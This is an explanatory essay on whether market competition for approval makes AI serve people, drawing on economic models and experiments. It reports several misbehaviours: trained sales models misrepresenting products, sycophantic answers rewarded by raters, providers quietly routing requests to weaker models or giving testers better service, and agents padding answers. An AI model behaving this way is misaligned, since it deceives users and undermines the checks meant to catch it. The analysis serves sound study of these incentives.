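# Can AI incentives be modelled as market competition for human approval?

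## The market argument and the terms it uses

The market argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is that competition for customers' approval and revenue will make AI systems serve people, as it makes firms serve them. A bakery that sells stale bread loses customers to the bakery across the street, and its owner must bake better bread or close. Customers don't have to judge the baker's character to get good bread. People who apply this reasoning to AI expect that a company whose chatbot annoys, cheats or endangers its users will lose revenue and then change or withdraw the chatbot. Over time, the AI systems still in use should mostly be ones that people have reason to like.

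Economists call the general idea "economic accountability". As CORE Econ's *Glossary*, part of a free online textbook, explains, firms must take account of the people they affect, because those that fail to do so lose profits or go out of business. Much of the idea's appeal is that it requires little of anyone's motives. *Alignment as equilibrium design*, a post about a paper its author wrote with Rohit Agrawal, Joshua Lin and Mark Braverman, credits free markets with producing useful behaviour from participants "regardless of their individual character", but adds that markets can fail badly without regulation and safeguards against monopoly. If the reasoning carries over to AI, people could get good service from machines whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

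The market argument has to distinguish a person's *approval* of an AI system from their *benefit* from it. Approval is a favourable judgement of the system, which the person shows by rating it, choosing it, continuing to use it or paying for it. Benefit is how much better off the system leaves the person by their own considered standards, whether or not they can tell. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) draws a related distinction between AI that follows people's revealed preferences, meaning the preferences that show in their choices, and AI that follows their interests. The market argument is a claim about interests, but its evidence consists of records of choices, such as ratings and sales figures.

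### Six premises

Spelled out, the argument needs six premises. A *provider* here is a company that develops an AI system and offers it to users.

1. Buyers' approval tracks their benefit. The systems that people rate highly and pay for are the ones that leave them better off.
2. Rivalry stops providers from pursuing their own aims at users' expense.
3. What wins approval persists and spreads, and what loses approval disappears.
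4. An AI system does the work that earns its reward, including when nobody is watching.
5. Most of the harm that an AI system causes falls on its buyer, who can respond by not buying.
6. Humans remain the paying customers and can switch to another provider.

A person can accept some of these assumptions and reject others, and the consequences depend on which ones fail. If approval does not track benefit, for instance because buyers cannot judge the quality of what they get, fiercer competition makes matters worse, because providers race to please people in ways that do them no good. If rivalry is weak, a provider can please its users just enough to keep them and otherwise pursue its own ends. If an AI system behaves well only under observation, it will win approval for the part of its work that customers see. If the harm falls on outsiders, satisfied customers keep paying for the service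 that causes it. And if humans stop being the customers, competition may serve whoever replaces them.

All six are also matters of degree and vary from product to product. For example, a tourist finds out within minutes whether a translation app has read the menu correctly, but may never find out whether another app's pension advice was sound.

The word "buyer" also needs care, because the person who pays for a system is often not the person it affects. *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) gives the example of an AI assistant for a doctor. The assistant could let the doctor spend longer with each patient and explain things more fully, or the managers of the practice could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. The technology is the same in both cases, and the outcome depends on market incentives. If the managers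 buy the assistant, its provider has to win their approval, and the patients' opinion matters only to the extent that patients can go elsewhere.

### Incentives, selection, equilibrium and externalities

CORE Econ defines an *incentive* as an economic reward or punishment that influences the benefits and costs of alternative courses of action. The economist Gary Becker applied the idea to crime, modelling an offender who weighs the gain from misconduct against the probability of detection and the severity of the punishment. If a fraud brings in 100 dollars and inspectors catch one fraud in ten, the fine has to exceed 1,000 dollars for fraud to lose money on average.

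*Alignment as equilibrium design* uses "incentive" to describe a property of training, without assuming that a model consciously weighs rewards and punishments. Training makes some behaviours more likely and others less likely. Saying that a model "has an incentive" to sound confident should mean only that its training favoured confident answers.

*Selection* occurs when some variants of a firm or an AI system persist and spread while others disappear, without anybody planning the result. Among firms, it can occur through bankruptcy or through imitation, when managers copy a rival's successful product. Selection may produce helpful AI systems or merely well-liked ones, depending on what determines which variants survive.

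An *equilibrium* is a state in which no participant can gain by changing only their own behaviour. It is stable but not necessarily good. For example, two chatbot companies might have 50 customers each while both chatbots are candid. If one company makes its chatbot flatter people, it rises to 60 customers. The other company then does the same, and each has 50 again. Neither company has more customers than it started with, but this is an equilibrium because a company that returned to candour alone would fall to 40.

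An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not reflected in its price. For example, a hotel owner who pays an AI service to write fake reviews may be satisfied with them, but travellers who had no part in the deal bear the cost when they book a bad room.

Economists also use the term *hidden action* for anything one party to an exchange does that the other cannot know or verify. Examples are how hard an employee works while the manager is out and whether an AI system does its work properly when unobserved. *Lock-in* means that an outcome is hard to change even though users consider an alternative better. It typically arises because a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it.

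### Moravec's robot companies

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an early and unusually complete version of the argument in *The Age of Robots* (1993). He forecast robots with human-level reasoning in the 2030s and an economy of fully automated companies by around 2050. Most people would live in what he called a long and comfortable retirement, on pensions that governments funded by taxing the companies.

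Moravec pointed out that a corporation can own property and make contracts but has no right to life, since competitors or the courts can kill it. In 2050, these companies' biggest expense is tax, and their income comes "mostly from choosy human customers". Common goods have by then become too cheap to yield much profit, so to pay its taxes a company must compete with others to keep inventing services that people want. Only those that succeed earn enough to survive. Voters tax the companies, the state distributes the proceeds to the population, and people spend the money on whichever companies please them.

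Human votes sustain this loop, since hardly anyone in 2050 would earn a living by making things. Moravec saw no reason to extend the vote to robots and called it one of the very few advantages humans would retain. But he saw a limit to its use, because companies would operate globally and a community that taxed them too heavily would drive them away and lose its income.

Moravec relied on law as well as customers to secure good conduct. He wanted a version of Isaac Asimov's fictional "Laws of Robotics" in each company's software, perhaps the whole of corporate law with human rights and antitrust provisions added. These companies would have no desire to cheat, though he expected some creative interpretations of the rules and allowed for a period of tuning. Lawful companies would have a standing duty to suppress outlaws, by refusing them services or even by force. Overgrown companies would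 have to split into competing ones. In this scheme, the law preserves competition, keeps companies honest when they are unobserved and protects outsiders, while the market has the narrower role of deciding what services people get.

Moravec saw trouble in this narrower job. Companies struggling to appeal to consumers would develop ever more accurate models of human psychology and act on them. The superintelligences running these companies, "just doing their job", would manipulate people "with subtle cues and nudges, like adults redirecting toddlers". This could happen without any company breaking its inbuilt laws. Customers would be content, and income would still flow to the company that pleased them best. But because the companies would be producing the approval as well as the services, a customer's contentment would no longer be good evidence that the customer was better off. This challenges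 the premise that approval tracks benefit, which is the premise Moravec's inbuilt laws do least to secure. He gave the point only a few sentences and proposed no remedy.

The last part of the essay, set in 2100 and beyond, no longer involves human customers. Some company divisions in space outlive their parent firms. They operate far from people and taxes, so their built-in laws seldom apply, and they redesign themselves without direction from human voters. Moravec still hoped that they would behave decently, because long-lived beings who trade with one another need a reputation for honesty. This is also a market argument, but the machines now need the good opinion of other machines, with whom they trade.

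Charles Platt interviewed Moravec for *Wired* in 1995. Elon University keeps the exchange in a database of predictions. Platt asked whether robots would look for loopholes, as businesses do. He objected that the rules for suppressing rogue companies were a second set of rules to repair the failure of the first, and said the system seemed fundamentally unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, and said that everything would depend on how people crafted the machines and the laws controlling them.

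### Barnett's version and its condition

The argument returned in 2024 in a more modest form, applied to products already on sale. In *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces*, a post on an effective altruism discussion forum, Matthew Barnett (2024) responded to the worry that the team that builds the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) may not represent humanity's goals. AGI means AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Barnett doubted there would be a "first AGI" in any meaningful sense, because he expected AI to become more general and capable in small steps. He also thought market forces and regulation would shape the values of AI systems more than their developers' values would.

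Barnett argued that AI companies, like a bakery, usually cater to what their customers want, and that those that do not tend to lose out to companies that do. Laws constrain them as well. Both pressures had already shaped commercial products such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and he saw no strong reason for them to stop working as AI advanced. He conceded that training and running AI systems costs less per unit at a large scale, so a few firms may dominate and rivals may find it harder to displace them. He also conceded that a government might take over AI development and monopolise it, and that developers might grow rich enough to hold great political power. He still judged the developers' own values to be a relatively minor factor. He concluded that people who want to influence AI should worry less about the character of leaders such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and more about market structures and institutions.

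Barnett's claim is about market forces and regulation together. If a provider improves its product because a regulator threatened a fine, that supports Barnett's claim but not the market argument.

Barnett's claim is also explicitly conditional on "assuming we solve the technical problems of AI alignment". Alignment here means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that its makers intend. Pressure from customers makes a company want its product to behave differently, but changing the product's behaviour is an engineering problem. Suppose that buyers of a programming tool want working software and the provider wants to supply it, but training has produced a tool that makes faulty software look as though it works. The buyers' pressure has then influenced what the provider wants without fixing the tool. The provider can retrain it, but only after somebody notices the fault. Without the alignment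 condition, then, Barnett's reasoning supports a prediction only about what providers will want, not about what their systems will do. Moravec's answer to the same difficulty was to write the law into the software, which also assumes that engineers know how to do so.

Barnett expects the condition to hold. In an April 2024 note in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread of short comments, he wrote that alignment will probably be "somewhat easy". He thought GPT-4 was more ethical and law-abiding than a large fraction of humans, even on strange thought experiments that were unlikely to be in its training data. He also argued that checking work is usually easier than doing it, so people could supervise a system slightly smarter than themselves, use it to help align a smarter one, and repeat the process. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that, by this reasoning, the much weaker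 GPT-2 could oversee GPT-4 through a chain of intermediate-sized models. He recalled experiments in which such chains helped with chess puzzles but not with judging a chatbot's answers.

The question was still open in late 2026. The podcaster Patel (2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo thought that unless AI companies slow down substantially, humans will probably lose control and misaligned AI systems will be "running the show" in a couple of years. Erdil thought this was much less likely to happen so soon. They also disagreed about how well future AI systems will treat people, and about how much it matters that current ones mostly seem nice. Anyone who agrees with Kokotajlo can accept all of Barnett's claims about customers and companies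 and still be just as worried.

### Three contests for approval

"Competition for approval" can refer to competition among companies seeking revenue, among candidate behaviours during a model's training, or among AI systems that sell things on their own. These meanings are easy to confuse.

Moravec and Barnett mostly have companies in mind. Paying customers judge a company's product, and the company loses money if it does badly. Its managers then use the figures to guess at the cause and decide what to change. This pressure is slow because it works through human decisions. It also applies to the product as a whole, so a provider can win customers with a lower price or faster service without changing its system's answers.

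A different contest takes place inside the company during *training on human feedback*, which adjusts a model so that it produces more of the answers people rate highly. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict the next piece of a text, have it write several answers to the same question, and ask people which is better. In the usual version, they then train a second model, the reward model, on these comparisons to predict the score a person would give. They adjust the first model over many rounds so that its answers score higher. The answers compete with each other, and those that lose become less probable. The raters who judge them may never have bought the product. According to *Alignment as equilibrium design*, training may push the model towards confident falsehoods if raters prefer answers that sound confident to answers that admit uncertainty, and the model may stop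 saying "I don't know", even when that is the right answer, if raters mark it as unhelpful.

The newest competition is between *AI agents*, systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf with some independence. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) surveys what may happen as agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little direct human oversight spread through the economy. It covers how they might interact with people and each other, and what institutions such markets would need. An agent that sells has to persuade a customer, who may be a person or another agent. If it fails, it loses the sale, and its owner may replace it with a copy of an agent that sold better.

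An experiment at Stanford University joined the selling contest to the training contest. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, gave two small language models, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family, descriptions of 1,024 electronic products from Amazon. For each product the model wrote two sales pitches. Twenty simulated customers, each with its own personality and all played by the model GPT-4o-mini, commented on the pitches and picked one. The experimenters kept the pitch that the majority preferred, together with the reasoning that the model had written before it, and discarded the other. They then trained the model on what they had kept, by minimising

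L(θ) = −E[log π_θ(m_y | a)],

where *a* is the product description, *m_y* is the preferred pitch with its reasoning, and π_θ(*m_y* | *a*) is the probability that a model with parameters θ writes *m_y* when it receives *a*. The smaller L becomes, the more probable the preferred pitches are. No term in the formula stands for whether a pitch is true. A second version of the training also had the model learn to predict the customers' comments.

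After this second kind of training, the Llama model's pitches beat those of its untrained version in about 56% of comparisons on new products. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. For example, the trained model advertised a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone" although the product description mentioned no silicone. El and Zou showed pairs of Llama pitches to real people, who also preferred the trained model's version, in 520 of 925 choices.

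Approval and deception did not always rise together, however. The simpler training brought the Qwen model almost no extra sales, but its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. In a parallel test with social media posts, the Llama model won more approval after training while its disinformation rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. These figures can't be used to estimate how often a commercial AI seller would mislead people, because the rates are low, the models were small and most of the customers were simulated. But it is clear how training on customers' choices could reinforce a false claim as readily as a true one, since the customers could not check the pitches against the product.

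### One tax question in three contests

A self-employed illustrator asks an AI tax assistant whether she can deduct the rent for the room where she draws, which also has a guest bed in it. Suppose the law allows the deduction only for rooms used solely for work, so the accurate answer is no unless she removes the bed. Suppose also that the tax office checks few returns, and does so about two years later.

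During training, a rater compares two draft answers to her question. One cheerfully confirms that the room qualifies and calculates a saving of 900 dollars. The other explains the rule and suggests moving the bed. A rater who does not know the rule will quite likely prefer the first draft, and training will then make such answers more common. A rater who is a tax accountant would choose the second. The result therefore depends on whom the developer hires and how long the raters have for each question.

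The company selling the assistant wants the illustrator to renew her subscription next spring. An answer she likes helps with that, but a penalty notice would not, and a newspaper story about thousands of penalty notices could ruin the business. A provider with many clients and a reputation to protect therefore has good reason to want accurate answers on points the tax office checks, but less reason on points it rarely checks. The provider can also keep subscribers in ways unrelated to accuracy, such as making it tedious to move old tax returns to a rival's service.

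Now suppose the assistant is an AI agent that finds its own clients in an online marketplace and takes a share of each refund. The illustrator chooses among dozens of agents before any of them has done any work, and the most visible difference between them is the refund each one forecasts. The illustrator hires the agent that promises 900 dollars over the one that mentions the guest bed. A public record of each agent's past penalties could reverse that choice, if clients checked it and the agents had been in business long enough to have one.

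Approval comes at a different time in each case. The marketplace client approves before the work begins, the rater a minute after reading the answer, and the subscriber at renewal a year later. The tax office gets involved after all three, if at all. If it never does, the illustrator is 900 dollars better off and has good reason to recommend the assistant to her friends, while other taxpayers make up the lost revenue.

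## Approval, payment and benefit when quality is hidden

Approval is most likely to track benefit when people can see what they are getting. The illustrator with the guest bed could not, and this is common because people mostly ask for advice on matters they can't judge for themselves. Economists have studied the same problem with doctors, car mechanics and newspapers. Their models show when wanting repeat customers gives a seller reason to do good work, and when it gives the seller reason to tell customers what they already believe.

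Payment is often a sign of approval, but a student may love a free chatbot and never pay for it, while an office worker may detest an assistant that their employer renews every year. Billing methods can also make customers pay more without benefiting more. Many AI services charge by the token, a short piece of text, often part of a word. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) points out that this gives an AI agent an incentive to write artificially long answers, so the client pays for padding. Users can also approve of answers that don't help them and dislike answers that do. Suppose two novelists send weak manuscripts to two chatbots. One novelist receives warm praise and gives the chatbot five stars, but thirty publishers then reject the book. The other receives a list of faults and angrily gives one star, but spends the next year fixing the book.

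### Search, experience and credence goods

How much approval can differ from benefit depends on what the buyer can find out, and when. In *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), the economist Phillip Nelson called the qualities a buyer can check by inspecting a product before purchase, such as the style of a dress, *search qualities*. Buyers can judge *experience qualities* only after purchase, and *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives wine as an example. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added *credence goods*, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them.

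Repairs and medical treatment are the standard examples of credence goods. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) attribute the problem to experts knowing better than customers what the customers need. A mechanic can replace an engine that only needed adjusting (overtreatment), or adjust it and charge for a new one (overcharging). The car runs either way, so its owner notices nothing. Undertreatment, where the customer needs the expensive repair but gets the cheap one, is easier to notice if the car breaks down again. They cite a US Department of Transportation survey which estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary.

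Most AI tasks have qualities of all three kinds.

| Task | The user can judge it at once | It shows in use | It may never show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for an online shop | Whether it passes a test run | Whether it copes with a busy day | A security hole that nobody has exploited yet |
| A holiday plan | Dates, price, number of train changes | Whether the hotel is pleasant | Whether the same money would have bought a better trip |
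| A diagnosis of back pain | Whether the explanation is clear | Whether the pain goes away | Whether it would have gone away without treatment |

Code that only has to run is close to a search good, since the user can run it before relying on it. A holiday plan is mainly an experience good and a diagnosis mainly a credence good. The category also depends on the buyer, because a security engineer may find in an afternoon a vulnerability that a shopkeeper would never find.

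The billing method affects which kind of abuse is tempting. An AI agent that charges by the token and also decides how much work a task needs has an incentive to do too much, like a mechanic who both diagnoses and repairs a car. A flat monthly fee removes that incentive but gives the provider a reason to spend less on each request, since requests cost it money and bring in no extra revenue. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) describes how a provider can profit by sending requests to a cheaper, weaker model. A user who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the provider did this or a good model happened to fail.

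### What a good name has to be worth

Sellers often deliver good quality even when buyers can't see it, and the usual explanation is that they want repeat business. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when that motive is enough to make sellers deliver good quality. They left out courts and regulators and assumed that managers care only about wealth, not about honesty for its own sake.

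In a simplified version of Klein and Leffler's argument, a seller charges a price *p* in each period for a service that costs *cH* to provide well and *cL* to provide badly. The interest rate per period is *r*. If the seller provides poor quality, buyers have a chance *d* of noticing in each period, and when they notice, they all leave for good. Klein and Leffler took *d* to be 1, so every buyer knows of the cheating by the next period. A smaller *d* extends their argument to quality that is harder to see.

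Cheating for one period saves *cH* − *cL*. It also puts the seller's future profit at risk. An honest seller earns *p* − *cH* in every later period, and at interest rate *r* that endless stream is worth (*p* − *cH*)/*r* today. The expected loss from cheating is *d* times this amount. Good quality therefore pays when *d*(*p* − *cH*)/*r* is at least *cH* − *cL*, or, rearranged, when

*p* − *cH* ≥ *r*(*cH* − *cL*)/*d*.

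Suppose good service costs 10 dollars to provide, poor service costs 6 and the interest rate is 0.1. If buyers always notice poor quality (*d* = 1), the seller needs a margin of 0.40 dollars to stay honest, so the price must be at least 10.40. The necessary margin rises to 4 dollars if buyers notice one time in ten, and to 40 if they notice one time in a hundred, which brings the price of honest service to 50 dollars. As *d* approaches zero, the margin grows without limit, and at zero no price is high enough to keep the seller honest.

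The market for good quality fails well before that point. If nobody values the good service at more than 15 dollars, the margin can't exceed 5 dollars, and the seller has an incentive to be honest only if *d* is at least 0.08. When *d* is lower, buyers who understand the seller's position will pay only for poor service, and they will receive it. Other buyers may pay 15 dollars for a service that cost the seller 6 dollars, and some of them will leave good reviews.

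Under this condition, if price competition pushes the price down to *cH*, the margin is zero and cheating pays even when every buyer finds out. In Klein and Leffler's solution, informed buyers refuse offers that are suspiciously cheap. Firms that cannot undercut each other then compete by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as signs, shop fittings and advertising. This spending works like collateral. An AI provider's spending on its brand, and perhaps on training its models, could play the same role. But buyers need some idea of costs to recognise a price too low to keep a provider honest, and few people know what it costs to answer a question with a large model.

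Reputation also needs a seller whom buyers can recognise and who expects to stay in business. Klein and Leffler assumed that a disgraced firm cannot start again in the same trade under a new name. They also noted that if everyone knows the date of the last sale, no premium secures quality, since the seller then has no future sales to lose. Buyers who foresee this will pay only for poor quality in the last period, so the seller has nothing to lose in the period before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Large AI companies have reputations to protect, but an anonymous AI agent in an online marketplace may not. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models an agent that must choose between keeping its reputation and exploiting it by misusing what clients have entrusted to it, where a better reputation gives the agent more to take.

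The rapid growth of AI use has opposing effects on the premium a firm needs. Klein and Leffler observed that a firm expecting demand to grow needs a smaller premium, because it has more future business to lose, but that newcomers who haven't heard of past cheating raise the premium. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) includes such newcomers in a model of AI services, where uninformed users replace those who leave in each period and false answers occur partly by chance.

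Chance errors can weaken reputation substantially. Suppose that good service fails visibly in 5% of periods and poor service in 10%, and that buyers leave after any failure. Good service then only halves the seller's risk of losing buyers in each period, and even an honest seller expects to lose the business eventually. The same reasoning as before gives a necessary margin of (*r* + *a*)(*cH* − *cL*)/(*b* − *a*), where *a* and *b* are the failure rates of good and poor service. With the earlier costs, this margin is 12 dollars, compared with 4 if good service never failed.

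### Advisers who gain by agreeing

In all the cases above, poor quality looks poor to anyone who notices it. The problem is worse if buyers judge quality by beliefs that may be mistaken, because a seller can then lose customers by doing good work.

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how workers can come to echo their supervisors even though the firm only wants them to make an effort. *Why Yes Men*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, explains how this happens. A boss needs to know some number, has a rough idea of it, and pays an employee to find out more. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate.

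Suppose the number is the cost of a bridge. The boss privately guesses 10 million dollars, and the employee's survey gives an estimate of 14 million. An employee who doesn't know the boss's guess should report 14 million, because an honest survey is then the best clue to that guess. An employee who has overheard the guess should report 10 million, and the boss will be pleased and pay the bonus without learning anything about the bridge.

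People who rate a chatbot's answers but can't check them are in the same position as the boss. If they go by their own opinions, training on human feedback rewards answers that match those opinions. The result is *sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to flatter users or side with what they already think. This incentive exists even when users aren't vain, if they have nothing better than their own opinions to judge by. How strongly real users reward sycophancy has to be measured by experiment.

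Hanson objected that in Prendergast's model a sensible boss would keep quiet about the estimate until the employee had reported, whereas real bosses with yes-men usually make their views plain. He suspected that they want to show dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their staff agree with them. Chatbot users also make their views plain, often in the question itself. Someone who asks "Why is my business plan so strong?" has revealed their opinion before getting an answer, like a boss who shares the estimate first. They could just as easily ask "What is wrong with this plan?" or present the plan as somebody else's.

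Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied to Prendergast that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. The fault may therefore lie in crude rewards rather than in the situation itself. A thumbs-up button is a very crude reward, and a subscription is hardly less crude. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, made the free-market argument that firms which rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real problem lies in government. That argument works where bad decisions appear in the firm's accounts, but it helps little if the customer receives the agreeable advice and never traces a loss back to it.

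Competition between advisers does not reliably solve this problem either. Nyman and Cummins found in *Yes Men in Tournaments* that competition among employees can itself turn them into yes-men, whose investment decisions agree too much with preconceived notions. An adviser may even pander for the client's own good. In the model in *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), the adviser shares the client's preferences but ignores the value of the client's fallback option. The adviser then favours options that look better to the client, although both would sometimes gain from another choice. A travel assistant might recommend a famous hotel over a better one that nobody has heard of, because the user would reject the unknown hotel and stay at home.

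### Slanted news

A newspaper is probably the closest parallel to a chatbot that informs millions of people. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) showed that slant can arise even when readers care only about the truth. Suppose a newspaper reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion. A reader who thinks this very unlikely will reasonably conclude that the newspaper has poor sources. A newspaper that wants a reputation for accuracy therefore has reason to hold such a story back, even if its editors believe it.

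In their model the world is in one of two states, L or R, and readers think R has a probability θ of at least one half. A few newspapers are perfect and always report the true state. An ordinary newspaper receives a signal that is correct with probability π and may report the signal or its opposite. Readers can't tell the two kinds apart. If readers never learn the truth, an ordinary newspaper avoids suspicion by reporting R exactly as often as they expect a perfect one to. In the most informative equilibrium, it turns a signal for L into a report of R with probability

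(2θ − 1)(1 − π) / [θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π].

If θ = 0.7 and π = 0.8, readers expect a perfect newspaper to report R in 70 stories out of 100. An honest ordinary newspaper would report R in 62 and L in 38, so to match the perfect one it has to switch 8 of those 38 L reports to R, or about 21%. Judged by readers' beliefs, its overall accuracy falls only from 80% to about 78%. But accuracy falls much more when the true state is L, which is when readers were wrong to begin with. An honest newspaper gets those stories right 80% of the time, and this one 63%.

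The model also makes approval ratings hard to interpret. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a 1979 experiment in which people rated studies of the death penalty as better conducted when the results supported their own view. They might simply have liked agreement, or they might have been making a sensible inference about which study to trust. A user who prefers the chatbot that agrees with them could have either reason.

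A newspaper that slants its report risks exposure if readers sometimes learn the true state afterwards. The slant shrinks as this feedback becomes more likely, and above a certain likelihood the newspaper reports honestly. Some evidence from weather and sport, where outcomes are soon known, fits this prediction. When weather forecasters predict a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. Between 1994 and 2000, sports editors at *The New York Times* picked one local football team, the Giants, more often than average and the other, the Jets, less often, so they showed no general favouritism towards New York. Weather and sport also differ from politics in other ways, so this evidence is suggestive rather than decisive.

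Rivalry can help because a competitor's report provides feedback. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, rivals who know the truth and guard their own reputations expose a slanted report, and with enough of them the slant disappears. But if one owner controls all the newspapers, the others confirm the first report, and adding more newspapers changes nothing. Agreement between two chatbots built on the same underlying model is also weak evidence, because they are likely to share mistakes even if no owner coordinates them.

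*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) reaches a gloomier conclusion by assuming that readers like having their beliefs confirmed, though they also dislike heavy slanting. A single newspaper then reports a weighted average of readers' beliefs and the facts. If readers think the economy is growing by 4%, the facts point to 2% and the two tastes are equally strong, the newspaper gives the impression that growth is 3%. Competition from a second newspaper for the same readers lowers the price but leaves the slant unchanged.

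When readers disagree with each other, competition gives anyone who reads a single newspaper more slanted news. A newspaper with no competitor slants towards the middle, provided that readers' beliefs aren't too far apart. If beliefs range evenly from −1 to +1, two competitors slant towards −1.5 and +1.5, positions more extreme than any reader's, because the further apart they are, the less they need to undercut each other's prices. But a conscientious person who reads both is well informed, because newspapers in this model slant by leaving facts out, and each one prints what the other omits. If both lean the same way, the reader learns only what the less slanted one prints.

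Which model fits AI better depends on whether users want accuracy but misjudge it, or want agreement for its own sake. Competition and later feedback can be expected to do much good only in the first case. Chatbots also lack a restraint that newspapers have. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that a newspaper with equal numbers of readers in two opposing camps reports honestly, because whatever it gains with one camp by slanting its reports, it loses with the other. This restraint depends on the newspaper printing the same story for everybody, whereas a chatbot writes a separate answer for each user and so can agree with both camps.

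### Raising the chance of detection

A defender of the market argument can reply that buyers are rarely this helpless. Repeat purchases, expert buyers, independent tests and warranties all raise *d*, and a moderate rise is often enough.

Repeat purchase is the most promising of these for everyday AI tasks. Many people use an assistant daily, and Klein and Leffler's reasoning implies that cheating is less of a problem when buyers come back sooner. If a period lasts one day instead of a year, an annual interest rate of 10% becomes about 0.027% per day. With the same costs of 10 and 6 dollars per period and a 1% chance of detection each day, the necessary margin falls from 40 dollars to about 11 cents.

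Having many users also makes poor quality more likely to be discovered. If each of 100 users independently has a 1% chance of noticing it, and any one of them can convince the rest, the chance that they all find out is about 63%. This calculation assumes that users can notice the fault and that it affects them all alike. If no user can ever recognise the fault, adding more users doesn't help. The assumptions fit a programming assistant whose code crashes, but they fit personal advice poorly, because one user's bad answer is weak evidence about the answers others received.

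Expert buyers seem to protect themselves. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may differ from other patients in health or habits, but the gap is what one would expect if surgeons recommended fewer doubtful operations to people who could recognise them. Experts don't seem to protect other patients automatically, because surgeons know which patients are doctors. An AI provider that sells one model to everyone is less able to treat experts differently, and a complaint from a hospital's specialists could improve the product for patients at home. Yet a chatbot can often infer how much users know from the wording of their questions, and training could teach it to be careful only with people who would catch a mistake.

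A large buyer can also detect differences in quality that no individual user can. Suppose one diagnostic system misses a certain disease in 2% of patients who have it and a rival misses it in 4%. No single patient could tell the systems apart, but a hospital chain that follows up 10,000 such patients for each system will count about 200 missed cases with the first and 400 with the second. For the chain, diagnosis is close to an experience good. However, somebody must pay for the follow-up and wait for the results, and by then the provider may have replaced the model.

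Independent testers can check quality for buyers who are too small to check it themselves. If users notice poor service 1% of the time and a tester has a separate 20% chance of exposing it in each period, *d* rises to about 0.21 and the necessary margin in the original example falls from 40 dollars to less than 2. Tests suit tasks with known answers, such as mathematics or code, better than advice to one person about a divorce. They also measure only the service the tester receives. A provider could send ordinary requests to a cheaper model and recognisable tests to its best one, so the tester has to look like an ordinary customer.

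Warranties go further by making the seller pay for failure directly. A provider could refund the fee for code that fails an agreed set of tests, because both sides can see the result. For a diagnosis, they would have to agree on whether the advice or the disease caused the harm. Klein and Leffler noted that writing and enforcing guarantees costs money, and that a firm's fear of losing customers may be the cheapest way to ensure it honours them. Payment by results can also discourage quality. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* describes some contracts under which a client who quits after the first failure owes nothing. A provider that expects the client to do so has no reason to pay for the better model.

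Dulleck and Kerschbamer explain that a warranty covering only the outcome doesn't prevent overcharging. A customer who pays only if the car runs is protected from undertreatment, but the garage can still do the cheap repair and bill for the expensive one. Asking for the old part back prevents this, though perhaps not a repair the car didn't need. In their model, prices alone can keep experts honest if customers are alike, it makes sense for the same expert to diagnose and treat, and either the customer can verify the treatment or liability rules out undertreatment. A mechanic who earns the same profit on either repair has no reason to recommend the wrong one. AI users have widely different needs and usually can't verify which model handled a request, but a second opinion from a rival system costs them very little.

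Markets for human experts often work better than such models predict. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) attributes this partly to experts who are more honest than self-interest requires and to customers who trust them anyway. It says that only liability reliably sustains these markets as an institution, and that enforcement is imperfect. When an AI system replaces the expert, its honesty depends on what its developers trained it to do. Sellers might attract customers by disclosing the objectives they gave the system, but customers who cannot judge the advice often cannot check the disclosure either.

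## What users reward: evidence on flattery, deception and choice

The models of advisers and newspapers explain why a seller might gain by agreeing with customers, but not how much real users reward agreement. Two experiments from 2026 seem to conflict on this. People slightly preferred the chatbot that flattered them less in one experiment, while most people picked the flattering one in the other.

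### Thirty decisions and a flattering adviser

Flattery is a bigger problem for the market argument if it damages people's decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* with 1,510 American adults and 30 decision problems that other economists had assembled. Some problems have a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill, while others depend on what a person wants, such as how much of three dollars to send to a stranger. Most of the problems involved real money, and each participant faced ten.

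After reading a problem, participants said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger little or a lot. In about a third of cases they then decided straight away. In the rest they first chatted for about three minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2. The baseline chatbot had instructions that made it resemble ChatGPT. A "more sycophantic" version had one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

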